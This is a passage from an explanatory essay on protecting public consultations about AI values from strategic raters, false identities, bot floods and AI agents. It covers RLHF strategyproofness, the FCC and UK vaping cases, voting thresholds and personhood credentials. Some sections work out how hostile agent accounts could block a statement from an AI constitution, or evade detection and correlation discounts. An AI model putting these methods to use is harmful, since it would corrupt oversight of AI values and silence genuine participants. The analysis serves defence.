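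People with a good reason may also be tempted to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns mostly from high-income users. These users mildly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Rankings do not show how much more the information matters to a student who needs it, so such a student could make up for this only by exaggerating.

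*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of the incentive to misreport preferences. One rater cares only about detail and another only about caution. Response A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while response B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on caution. If both raters are honest, A's total value is 1 and B's is 0.75, so the model learns to give A. If the first rater pretends to dislike caution as much as they like detail, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater's real value then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

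They also show that, in a method designed for raters with differing preferences, one strategic rater can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad. To do this, the rater has to answer every comparison as a person with different values would. That would be tedious for a human with hundreds of comparisons, but an agent could do it after a single instruction.

### The cost of strategyproof training

Ruling out these incentives completely can greatly reduce raters' average satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. With 1,000 raters, that is a thousandth, and more data does not help. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to rules that involve chance. A strategyproof method has to follow one rater, choose between two fixed options or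 pick among such rules by lottery. Suppose everyone has a different favourite that nobody else likes, but they all share a second choice almost as good. The shared choice would satisfy everybody, yet a method that follows one rater would choose that person's favourite.

Their alternative leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature of a response, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for every feature. The model then learns the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins. If the estimates were perfect, raters would never gain by lying, but an error can turn a median weight from positive to negative, which leaves some scope for manipulation. That scope shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons.

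The method also loses some accuracy even when everyone is honest. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible behaviours, the loss is at most:

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

Here d is the number of features, k the number of raters and n the number of comparisons per rater. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. If the number of raters doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant. Going from 10 raters to 1,000 takes 10,000 times as many comparisons from each. The formula gives an upper limit, and the actual loss may be far smaller.

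The guarantee also requires that the developer can adjust every feature independently of the others. That assumption fails for a fixed budget, and it would fail for a chatbot whose answers cannot be both brief and complete. The developer must also know which answers came from which rater, because someone with several accounts would otherwise count several times in each median.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests less drastic defences, such as replacing the Borda-like average with a rule that is harder to manipulate, asking raters for more than simple comparisons, and explicitly modelling the differences between them. These would make misreporting less rewarding but wouldn't rule it out.

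Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary RLHF, at least in an idealised case. They assume that raters always choose the response they prefer, that training and everyday use involve the same questions, and that a fixed set of features captures everyone's preferences. Under these assumptions, the trained model has on average the same effect as picking a rater at random for each question and following their choice. Lying cannot help, because a rater who lies gets a worse answer whenever they are picked.

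This differs from the Borda result because the two analyses assume different uses of the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a developer who looks for the highest-scoring response, so a small change in the scores can change which response wins. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume a model that keeps varying its answers in proportion to people's support for them. Developers train models to favour high-scoring responses, so real training probably leaves some incentive to misreport.

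Following a random rater can reduce overall welfare, because a small group may care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose, and the random draw will usually go against that group. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this loss has no upper limit. When they applied the method to real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, however, the loss was limited. The 2,387 people in the chatbot data often had opposing preferences, but not in the pattern that causes large losses, where a minority with intense preferences faces a mildly opposed majority.

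## Many identities and coordinated campaigns

A participant who wants more influence in a discussion can send several agents under different names. An organiser who receives 500 nearly identical answers may suspect this, but the answers could also come from 500 members of a patients' association who copied a text it wrote for them, or from 500 strangers who asked the same chatbot for help.

If one actor runs all 500 accounts, the organiser has heard from one participant, and the other 499 accounts fail on uniqueness. The association's members are 500 participants who have each decided to back a shared text. The chatbot's users are also 500 participants, but their answers partly repeat the model's, so the answers are not fully independent, even though nobody coordinated them. Deleting duplicates would treat all three cases alike, removing the one actor's extra accounts but also the responses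 of about a thousand real people.

### When a shared script is legitimate

Few people have time to read a long policy proposal, and joining an organisation that reads it for them is an ordinary way to take part in politics. Petition signatures are accepted as genuine even though the signers did not write the petition. Goodin's account of deference also applies here, because members who have checked that an association shares their values have a reason to adopt its words. Prewritten text matters most to people who write with difficulty or in a second language. A rule against identical text would favour professional lobbyists, who have the resources to word every submission differently.

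When 500 answers follow the same script, the organiser learns only one argument and the number of people behind it. If the script misdescribes the proposal, all 500 answers contain the same mistake.

Campaigns lose legitimacy when they hide who is behind them, pay for opinions or submit answers for people who never agreed. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reports a study of an Australian government consultation on vaping. The study found that 26% of responses from individual e-cigarette users contained text from a template supplied by the tobacco and vaping industry. The World Health Organization calls this *astroturfing*, which means faking a grassroots movement that a company secretly controls. The vapers were apparently real, and many may have meant what they sent. The researchers objected that the template let the industry avoid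 the requirement to declare conflicts of interest. Requiring campaigns to name their sponsors would address this objection without discarding anyone's answer.

Payment is harder to handle, because the organiser may not find out about it. The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions, government told* (2024) reports that someone told the Irish government that a vaping firm had offered financial incentives for submissions to a consultation. The health department had wanted views only from residents of Ireland, but a US lobbying group with links to the tobacco industry publicised the consultation abroad. Because the department had collected no identifying information, it could not show that any response was fraudulent.

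### Net neutrality, 2017

The largest known case of false identities in a consultation happened without modern AI. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. New York's attorney general found that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

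Two sources account for about 90% of the fake comments. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced roughly 8.5 million in favour of repeal. Another 7.7 million, which supported the existing rules, apparently came from a single college student in California using many identities, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

The industry's campaign was more complicated because it set out to collect real people's support. It hired lead generators, companies that gather consumers' details for marketers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021), the campaign submitted millions of fake comments. The lead generators had copied real people's names and addresses without their consent. Those comments would have passed a check that each name belongs to a living person, so such a check doesn't establish uniqueness in the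 sense that matters, that the named person took part.

Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud but criticised them for ignoring warning signs. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. A sponsor can therefore believe it is paying for organising and receive false identities instead. The same could happen to an advocacy group that hires a contractor to mobilise its supporters with agents.

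### Disposable vapes, 2023

The UK health department's consultation on smoking and youth vaping, which ran for eight weeks from October 2023, is the best-documented case of automated interference. The department received 118,756 responses, judged 90,835 of them to be the work of bots, and analysed the other 27,921 (UK government, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation*, 2024).

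The bots were recognizable because their data did not fit the path of a person filling in the form by hand, many responses were duplicates, and the responses arrived at high frequency from a small number of internet addresses.

In October 2026, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of the episode in *Tobacco Control*, based on the department's reports and its answer to a freedom of information request. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), they found that 90,833 of the flagged responses answered only three questions. More than 99.9% of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, all of them listed social media as the place where the respondent had heard of the consultation, and none contained free text.

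The bots would have reversed the result on that question. If the department had counted every response, 81.3% would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, whereas 79.6% of the responses it accepted supported them. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) says that no earlier peer-reviewed study had documented bots interfering on this scale in an official consultation on public health.

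The evidence that software sent these responses is strong, but it all comes from the department. Officials refused Maani and Gilmore's first request because of its cost, and refused a narrower one under exemptions in the freedom of information law. They eventually released the content of the responses but not the technical data behind the classification. The researchers could therefore confirm what the flagged responses contained, but not that the department had flagged the right ones. A large error seems unlikely, because it is hard to see how 90,833 people would independently choose to answer the same three questions out of several dozen.

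Maani and Gilmore think the scale and uniformity of the responses point to a coordinated campaign, and they note that the tobacco industry has organised mass submissions before. But they write that they do not have enough information to attribute the responses to any source or commercial sponsor.

Press coverage described the culprits as AI bots, but the study, as Bot Mutiny points out, does not name a technology, and the government wrote only of "automated programmes". A short script that ticked three boxes would have been enough. The case is therefore weak evidence about what AI agents are doing now, but it also suggests that the department was lucky not to face a more capable attacker. The bots left all 27 of the form's free-text boxes empty. An agent like the one Westwood built could have completed the whole form at human speed, as a different invented person each time, and might have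 shown none of the three warning signs.

The department also required everyone to declare any links to the tobacco industry. In all, 307 respondents declared links, and the department reported their views separately and gave them no weight in its decision. It did not ask about links to the vaping industry. Maani and Gilmore recommend that future consultations ask more explicit questions about conflicts of interest. Such questions would help identify real people who follow a sponsor's script, since some of them will answer honestly, but a bot's operator can tick "no".

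### Surges without a plan

AI can also produce a flood of similar submissions without anyone coordinating them. Schmitz and colleagues call this *agentic flooding* in the August 2026 study of 84 surges in demand on public services. The term applies when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service and the surge substantially strains that service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, so the term does not imply that software filed anything by itself.

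To find cases, they had a language model with web search propose services that might be affected, covering 13 areas of government in 12 countries. This gave 2,288 candidates. A second model then searched for evidence on each one and filled in a standard template, and the first model reviewed the record sceptically, for up to five rounds. The lead author made the final decision. A case had to meet three criteria:

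- there was a plausible way for AI to make the service cheaper or easier to use
- official statements or another good source showed that demand had changed accordingly
- the government body concerned, or a reputable outside source, attributed the change to AI.

Fewer than one candidate in 25 passed. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26.

An official's attribution of flooding to AI is useful evidence because caseworkers see the text that arrives and can tell when letters suddenly become longer and more legalistic. But only 25 cases include figures on volume over time, and in some of these the rise began before ChatGPT's release. One person judged all the cases, so it is unknown how often another reader would have disagreed. Schmitz and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from their data how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused.

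They argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries to have made the same mistake independently. That may be less unlikely than it sounds, because officials read the same news, and by 2025 "people are using ChatGPT" was an obvious explanation for any unexpected surge in paperwork. If the attributions share a source, 58 of them should count as fewer than 58 independent observations, just as responses from 58 agents running on one model should.

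The study is more convincing about the kind of AI use involved. Of the 84 cases, 76 involved more complex requests, 50 involved a larger number of requests, and 42 involved both. Most involved ordinary people acting in good faith, and only a few were organised campaigns, such as mass requests for government documents or mass challenges to voters' registrations. Wording is poor evidence of whether there is a campaign, because separate users of the same chatbot can produce similar text, and an organiser can ask a model for 500 versions of one letter.

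The method probably misses the cases most relevant to a vote on short statements, because officials notice AI in long texts but can't tell an agent's ticks in a form from a person's. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that officials may not yet be attributing such surges to AI.

Governments have sometimes responded bluntly. Japanese authorities blocked comments on a national energy plan from certain internet addresses, and authorities in both Japan and Germany dismissed consultation responses in batches. Schmitz and colleagues think that fees, limits and similar obstacles will usually stop a flood of responses, but will also make it harder for people who are poorer or less comfortable online to take part. In a public input process, this changes the makeup of the sample as well as its size, and those people may have different views on how AI should behave.

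### Why no ordinary voting rule is safe

An organiser might hope to make false accounts harmless by choosing a better way of counting. Two theoretical results limit what counting can do.

*The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, gave the problem of false identities its usual name. Douceur considered networks whose members know one another only through messages. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pass as several, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources and coordination.

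Douceur also considered requiring each identity to complete a task that takes effort. Even if everyone has to do the task at the same moment, an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can still pass as ten participants. If the tasks can be done at different times, the attacker can do them one after another and create any number of identities. Puzzles used to check that respondents are human have this weakness, because they must be easy enough for the least able participant, and an operator with many agents has far more capacity than that person. Unlike Douceur's networks, a consultation has a central organiser who could check identities, and his result suggests there is little hope of managing without such checks.

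In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008), Vincent Conitzer asked whether a voting rule could remove the incentive to use false names. He required the rule to treat all voters alike and all options alike, and to ensure that nobody could gain by casting extra votes or by not voting.

Suppose a vote between two options must give nobody a reason to vote under false names or to abstain. Once one person has voted yes, another yes vote cannot raise the chance of a yes result, because the first voter could then gain by casting it under a false name. It cannot lower the chance either, because someone who wanted a yes would then do better not to vote. The same holds for no votes, so the result can depend only on whether each side has any supporters. If both do, treating them equally means tossing a coin, even if 999 people voted yes and one voted no.

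Conitzer proved that, even with more options, only one kind of rule meets all four requirements. With some fixed probability, it picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin between them if the voters disagree. An organiser who wants the result to depend on how many people support each option has to stop people from voting twice, or accept that they sometimes gain by it.

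### Requiring more than a majority

Gal Shahaf, Ehud Shapiro and Nimrod Talmon found a way round this by favouring the status quo over other options and assuming a limit on the number of false accounts. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes the two properties they require. *Safety* means that false accounts cannot change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters, and *liveness* means that genuine voters can still change it even when false accounts vote against the change.

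Let σ be the largest share of votes that could come from false accounts. A proposal passes only if it receives more than a share ½ + τ of all votes, where τ is the extra margin above a simple majority. As *Safe Voting* (2020) restates the theorem, this is safe when every voter takes part and

σ ≤ 2τ

So the margin has to be at least half the share of false accounts. Suppose that up to 200 of 1,000 votes are false. The margin is then 10 percentage points, and a proposal needs more than 600 votes. Even if all 200 false accounts support it, it still needs the votes of more than 400 of the 800 genuine voters, which is a majority. The rule is equivalent to adding 200 votes for the status quo and requiring an ordinary majority.

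Liveness is harder to satisfy than safety. If the false accounts all oppose a change, the genuine voters must reach the higher threshold alone. The table shows what this requires with the smallest margin that safety permits.

| Share of false accounts | Votes needed for a change | Support needed among genuine voters if all false accounts oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | More than 52.5% | More than 55.3% |
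| 10% | More than 55% | More than 61.1% |
| 20% | More than 60% | More than 75% |
| 30% | More than 65% | More than 92.9% |
| One third | More than 66.7% | Impossible |

When one third of the votes are false, genuine voters cast only 66.7% of the total, so even a unanimous vote among them isn't enough. False accounts submitted 76% of the responses to the vaping consultation, far too many for any threshold to protect the result. The rule is suited to the small share of false participants left after screening. The tests by Zhang and colleagues imply a share of 3.7% for Prolific, at which a threshold of about 51.9% would be safe in a yes-or-no vote.

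The organiser has to estimate σ, and an attacker will try to make that estimate too low. Abstention makes σ harder to estimate because agents vote more reliably than people do. If 100 of 1,000 registered accounts are false and all of them vote, but only half of the 900 genuine people do, the false accounts cast 18% of the votes instead of 10%.

In a consultation on AI values, the status quo would normally be the developer's existing rule, so adding protection against false accounts also makes that rule harder to change. If no existing rule covers a question, someone has to decide which answer counts as the status quo, and that choice could settle a close vote.

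### Blocking a statement under group-aware consensus

Anthropic's 2023 experiment ranked statements by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when agreement is high in every opinion group. This makes it hard for false accounts to get an unpopular statement adopted but easy for them to block a popular one.

Consider a statement that a chatbot should disclose when a company has paid for a recommendation. Suppose 90% of each of two groups agree, giving a score of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An advertiser then enters accounts that vote alike and unlike everyone else. Polis forms its groups from voting patterns, so the accounts may become a third group. If 10% of that group agree, the score becomes

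0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081

This is far below Anthropic's cutoff of 0.723, although nine in ten genuine participants support the statement. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a known attack.

However, Anthropic set that cutoff by rank, so a statement's selection depends on how its score compares with the others. If the third group rejected every statement equally, all the scores would fall together and the same statements would be chosen. To keep a statement out, the accounts have to reject it while supporting most of its rivals, and still vote differently enough from everyone else for the software to group them separately.

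They may not need to form a group at all. This example uses the actual group sizes, 708 and 386, and assumes that everybody votes on the statement. If 100 accounts with 10% agreement are placed in the smaller group, agreement there falls to about 74% and the score to 0.66. In the larger group, the same accounts would bring the score to just under 0.721, so the statement misses 0.723 in both cases.

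A patient attacker could use fewer accounts by having them vote like the smaller group on everything except the target. If all 386 members of that group voted on a statement with 90% support in both groups, 47 hostile accounts would be enough to bring it below 0.723. But participants saw only part of the list. The 38,252 votes average at most 139 for each of the 275 statements that survived moderation, and about 49 of those would come from the smaller group. At that level, six hostile votes would be enough.

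Promoting a statement takes more accounts than blocking one. When agreement is around 85%, a vote against changes the rate almost six times as much as a vote in favour. With 49 votes in the smaller group, two votes against would push a statement with 86% agreement in both groups below the 0.723 threshold, while a statement with 84% would need eight votes in favour to rise above it.

To do any of this, the attacker would have to get accounts onto the panel, have them selected for this study and pass its screening. The accounts must also see the target statement, which is easy for an agent because it can keep voting indefinitely. To imitate the smaller group, the attacker would need some knowledge of its opinions, which might be available from the published results of an earlier consultation. The number of accounts needed for an attack through a separate group depends on how the software divides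 participants into groups. An organiser could find this number in advance by adding simulated accounts to the votes from a previous round.

The organiser could also recalculate the ranking many times, each time leaving out a small cluster of participants who vote alike, and look closely at any statement whose place depends on one cluster. This would flag the advertiser's accounts, but also every real minority whose objection had kept a statement out, and the score is meant to protect such minorities. The organiser could use the results to decide which clusters to investigate, but not to determine whether the participants in them are real.

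### Closed recruitment

In a closed process, the organiser chooses the participants and nobody can volunteer, so an attacker needs many more accounts than will take part. If an organiser draws 1,000 people at random from a panel of 100,000, an attacker gets on average one place for every 100 accounts on the panel. Getting six places, as in the last example, would take about 600 accounts. A panel that lets members pick their own studies gives much less protection, because the attacker's accounts can all apply for the same study.

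Drawing participants from an official register or a list of postal addresses is safer still, since an attacker cannot easily add entries to either. But the organiser has to trust that a person at the address answers the invitation.

Closed recruitment also excludes people who care about the subject but were not selected. A community that makes up 0.5% of the population can expect five places among 1,000, too few to form an opinion group of its own. Its members could not gain more places by organising, which is how small communities usually get heard.

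An organiser could combine the two by taking percentages from a closed sample and inviting arguments from anybody. In the open part, an argument would count the same whether it arrived once or 10,000 times, so submitting it under extra identities would gain nothing. When the UK consulted on plain cigarette packaging, an earlier case that Maani and Gilmore cite, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came through campaigns. That left 2,444 others, few enough for officials to read. But this approach would ignore real signatures that campaigners had gathered. Reporting the number of signatures next to the argument, without adding it to the percentages, would at least keep that support on record.

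### Discounting votes that move together

A less drastic defence lets everyone in but gives less weight to participants who always vote alike. The idea comes from public funding. In *quadratic funding*, many people give money to projects and a central fund tops up the gifts, so that a project receives

funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one person's contribution. The formula rewards broad support. One person who gives $100 brings the project $100, while 100 people who give $1 each bring it $10,000. It rewards false accounts just as generously, since one person can split $100 among 100 of them.

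The square multiplies out to the $100 in contributions plus a bonus of $2 for each of the 4,950 possible pairs of donors. In 2019 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed reducing the bonus for a pair the more often its members fund the same projects. Later designs called *plural funding* also give more weight to agreement between people who have little else in common. If the 100 accounts always act together and the reduction cancels their entire bonus, the project gets only the $100 in contributions.

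A consultation could apply the same principle to votes by counting a bloc of participants at its effective sample size, calculated from the average correlation between their voting records. A hundred accounts that vote identically would count as one. But the formula would also penalise real people who agree because they share an experience. If 100 deaf participants agreed on captions, transcripts and much else, with an average correlation of 0.5, they would count as about two people.

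An attacker can avoid the discount more easily than members of a real community can. Agents can give each account the opinions of a different invented person, as Westwood's program did, and make the accounts agree only on the target statement. The correlation across the whole record would then be close to zero, and the accounts would keep nearly all their votes. Members of a real community could do the same only by misreporting what they think, so once attackers know about the discount, it will fall mainly on honest people.

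It also works against group-aware consensus, because it takes influence away from the same small, distinctive groups that the score protects.

The effective-sample formula is therefore better for estimating how uncertain a result is than for deciding how much each person's vote should count. An organiser can publish the plain count, recalculate it with correlated blocs discounted, and investigate if the two differ. The investigation should look for signs of common control, such as shared devices, shared payment details or accounts that enrolled within minutes of one another. The UK health department excluded responses because of how they had arrived, not because they opposed its policy, which is a large part of why its correction is credible. These signs can mislead. The residents of a care home may all answer through one internet connection with help from the same member of staff, so an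 organiser should give them a way to show that they are separate people before excluding them.

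## Proving that each participant is one real person

Residents of a care home who share one internet connection could prove that they are separate people by sending the organiser copies of their passports. But the organiser would then have a file linking each name to that person's views on how a chatbot should discuss politics, religion or suicide. A *personhood credential* avoids this because it is a digital token that shows its holder is a distinct real person without revealing who. The idea goes back to work on anonymous credentials in the 1980s. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue for using it against AI-run accounts and list public input on AI as one of the uses. The group includes staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project.

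### What each method establishes

The credential's issuer must first make sure that nobody enrols twice. One way is to rely on a document that people can get only once, such as a passport. Many passports contain a chip with data signed by the issuing state, so software can detect a forgery. Americans usually prove their identity online with a photo of a driving licence and a selfie, and AI can fake both. Fraudsters can also buy photos of real people holding up their passports.

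The best-known biometric system is World ID, developed by Tools for Humanity. A device called the Orb scans a person's iris, and the system checks whether that person has enrolled before. Biometrics can work for people without an official identity document, who number about 850 million, because nearly everyone has some body part that a machine can scan. But an iris scan doesn't show where someone lives, so it could not establish on its own that a participant is a US adult.

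In a *vouching network*, trusted members confirm that a newcomer is real. This is good evidence that the newcomer exists, but someone with two separate circles of friends may get a credential through each.

A *pseudonym party* stops people from signing up more than once by having everyone turn up in person at the same time. Each person leaves with one token and does not have to give a name. The method works because nobody can be in two places at once, but covering a whole country would require simultaneous events that everyone could get to. Adler and colleagues mention such parties only as a way to find the first trusted members of a vouching network.

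An organiser can also do without credentials by drawing addresses at random from an official register and inviting one resident of each to attend in person.

| Method | Is there a real person? | Only one entry each? | From the intended population? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of an identity document | Weak evidence, since AI can fake it | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Passport chip | Yes | Yes, except for people with two passports | Shows nationality and age |
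| Iris scan | Yes, if the scanner is secure | Yes, within one system | No |
| Vouching network | Usually | Weak evidence | Only if the network is local |
| Pseudonym party | Yes | Yes, if all events happen at once | No |
| Random address, attendance in person | Yes | Yes, one seat per invitation | Yes, for people with an address |

### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues sketch a design with three steps:

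1. *Enrolment.* The issuer checks that the applicant is real and new. The applicant's phone creates two linked numbers, a private key that stays on the phone and a public key that the issuer adds to its list of valid keys. The issuer can record that someone has used a particular passport without recording which key that person received.
2. *Proof.* To enter a consultation, the phone sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that convinces the organiser that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is "I hold a private key that matches some public key on the issuer's list".
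3. *Pseudonym.* The phone also sends a code computed from the person's credential and the name of the consultation. The same person always gets the same code for the same consultation, so a second attempt to enter is obvious.

Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat (2025), in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, give a formula for the code, designed for the European Union's planned digital identity wallet:

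nym = PRF_pns(scp || idx)

Here pns is a secret number unique to each person, scp identifies the service, idx is a counter, and || joins scp and idx. PRF is a pseudorandom function, so its output looks random to anyone who doesn't know pns. The issuer certifies pns without seeing it and accepts only one per person. The zero-knowledge proof also shows that the phone computed the code from the certified number, so nobody can make up a new code.

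The values of scp and idx determine what counts as "the same consultation". Mayrhofer and colleagues recommend using the service's web address as scp. With nothing else in the formula, a person would have the same pseudonym in every consultation on that website, and the organiser could gradually build a profile of their opinions. The organiser can prevent this with the counter, by accepting only the value 1 in its first consultation and only 2 in its second. Each person then gets one entry in each, and nobody can link the two, but the organiser can't bar someone it caught cheating in the first consultation from the second.

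### Wallets and World ID at the end of 2026

EU countries had until 24 December 2026 to offer their residents a digital identity wallet, a phone app that stores official documents and lets people prove facts about themselves. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 had delivered one. A Latvian official has since said that practically no country will meet the deadline, and Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) adds that the European Commission is still working on the certification requirements.

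Even a finished wallet might not limit people to one entry. Mayrhofer and colleagues want users to be able to hold several pseudonyms with the same service, for example to keep family purchases separate from business orders. They describe stopping one person from running many accounts as a possible secondary goal. An organiser would have to check that the wallet can enforce one entry per person before relying on it.

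World ID is already in use but reaches few people in some countries. About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to company figures in Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Even if all 1.1 million lived in the United States, they would be about a third of 1% of its population. An organiser who required World ID from Americans today would be sampling from this small group, which may also be unusual because people who agree to the scan can receive a cryptocurrency token (Fortune, 2025).

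### Linking an agent to a verified person

A delegated agent needs a further credential that ties it to the person it represents. In March 2026, World introduced AgentKit, which lets agents act on behalf of verified humans, according to Biometric Update. The software companies Okta and Vercel are working with World on tools to verify that a real person approved certain actions by an AI system. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World's products for banks also included agent verification by October.

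*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who an agent acts for, from delegation, which limits what it may do. A consultation needs both. Binding lets the organiser count one vote per person, no matter how many agents that person runs. Delegation prevents an agent from entering other consultations when it only has permission to answer one.

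The technology is further along in shopping than in consultations. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user's signed authorisation is valid only for a transaction with particular contents. Other researchers have added a check that stops anyone from using the same authorisation twice. A consultation could copy this by having the person's phone sign the completed ballot, so that the signature would no longer match if the agent changed a vote afterwards. This is stronger evidence than a general permission to vote because it ties the approval to specific answers, though the person can still approve those answers with one tap, without reading them.

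### What a credential does not show

A valid proof with a new pseudonym shows that the account is using a credential that the issuer gave to a real person, and that nobody has yet used that credential in this consultation. It does not show that this person is the one using it now, or that whoever is using it read the question.

The credential therefore helps show that each participant is a different person, but it provides no evidence that they wrote their answers, thought about them, reached them independently or meant them. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could hand a verified dating profile to an agent, and that a service that bans this may find it hard to detect.

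### Lent, sold and stolen credentials

Adler and colleagues also warn of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them over to software. Limiting each credential to one entry makes this more expensive, because an attacker needs a separate credential for every vote. Buying votes is still worthwhile if

V > n × (p + c)

where V is what the changed result is worth to the attacker, n is the number of votes needed, p is the price of a credential and c is the cost of running an agent to use it. In other words, the value of each vote, V/n, must exceed p + c.

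The agent that evaded Zhang and colleagues' detection tests cost $6.23 per survey. If a credential costs $50, each fraudulent vote would cost $56.23. In an earlier example, six hostile votes were enough to keep a popular statement out of a constitution like Anthropic's, and they would cost about $337. If the statement would require chatbots to disclose paid recommendations, and an advertiser expected to lose $100,000 from it, each of the six votes would be worth almost $17,000 to the advertiser. Overturning a 400-vote lead in a simple majority vote would take 401 extra votes and cost about $22,500, still less than the advertiser's expected loss.

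Credentials are a better defence against people who run agents for the fee. Even if an agent cost only 10 cents to run per survey, it would have to complete 56 surveys at $1 each to recover the price of a $50 credential. Adler and colleagues recommend that credentials expire or that holders regularly prove they still control them. If the credential expired after a month, the agent would have to complete almost two surveys a day to break even.

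The real price of a vote could be well below $50. Selling a credential outright commands a higher price because supply is limited and the seller loses access to everything else it opens. Someone who lends it for one consultation gives up very little, and in a paid consultation might also keep the fee without doing the work. The privacy protection helps keep the price of lending low, because each service sees a different pseudonym and a person whom one organiser bars for cheating can carry on as normal everywhere else.

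Stealing someone's identity is harder when participants need a credential than it was in the 2017 net neutrality consultation, when copying people's names and addresses was enough to submit comments for them. A thief would need control of each victim's credential. Victims who try to take part will discover that someone has already used their entry, but those who never planned to take part may not notice. Issuers can make stolen credentials less useful by replacing them quickly, but if replacement is too easy, people can falsely claim to have lost theirs and collect several.

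### Who refuses, and who is left out

Tchernichovski and Jacoby argue that strict identity checks could bring back the sampling bias that online platforms spent two decades reducing. They think more verification always means more surveillance, and that the people most likely to refuse biometric checks are the ones online recruitment was best at reaching. These include people outside rich Western democracies, undocumented workers and political minorities.

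This bias can be larger than the error that the checks remove. Suppose a consultation asks whether AI companies may store conversations for safety reviews. One person in five is wary of official registers, and 30% of them say yes, compared with 60% of everyone else, so true support is 54%. If only 10% of the wary group have a credential, compared with half of the others, a consultation that requires one would measure support at 58.6%, which is 4.6 points too high. Now suppose there is no check and agents make up 3.7% of participants, as the tests by Zhang and colleagues imply for Prolific. The agents could shift the result by at most two points, even if they all voted the same way.

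Checking that each participant is one real person would be well worth it on a platform like Mechanical Turk, where the implied share of agents was 39.5%. It may also be worthwhile in an open consultation that a campaign has reason to attack. But the check could put off wary people, and weighting the answers by age, gender or income would not fully remove the resulting bias, because wary people may differ from others of the same age and income.

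Some people are willing to enrol but find it difficult. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential based on government documents, and repeated authentication is especially hard for older people who are less comfortable with technology. An organiser can reduce the bias by accepting more than one kind of proof, including an in-person check.

### Privacy and the power of issuers

A consultation's records may outlast the cryptography that protects them. Mayrhofer and colleagues warn that if a person's secret number leaks, others may be able to link that person's past pseudonyms. They add that a future quantum computer could also do this in one of the two constructions they describe. Someone's answers about religion could then become traceable to them years later.

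Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups think the EU wallet's safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warns in *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (III)* that issuers and services could combine their data to identify people. Adler and colleagues' proposed design is meant to protect users even if issuers and services do this, though websites can still track people through their browsers.

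World ID has met stronger resistance. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, data protection regulators in Bavaria, Brazil, Kenya, South Korea and Spain have investigated it, and some have ordered users' data deleted. The company says it stores no biometric data and keeps the verification information on the user's phone.

An issuer can also abuse its position by refusing to enrol certain people or creating false credentials for itself. False credentials would be hard to spot because the system hides who is behind each one. Adler and colleagues therefore favour having several issuers, so that nobody depends on a single one. But an organiser who accepts credentials from three issuers may get three entries from one person. If 50 of 1,000 participants each submitted three entries, the consultation would have 100 extra entries.

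Control of the issuer is especially important when the consultation is about AI. Sam Altman runs OpenAI and also co-founded and chairs Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID. If OpenAI used World ID to consult the public about its own rules, critics would have to trust one of his companies to verify the participants and another to act on the answers.

### Seats that nobody can volunteer for

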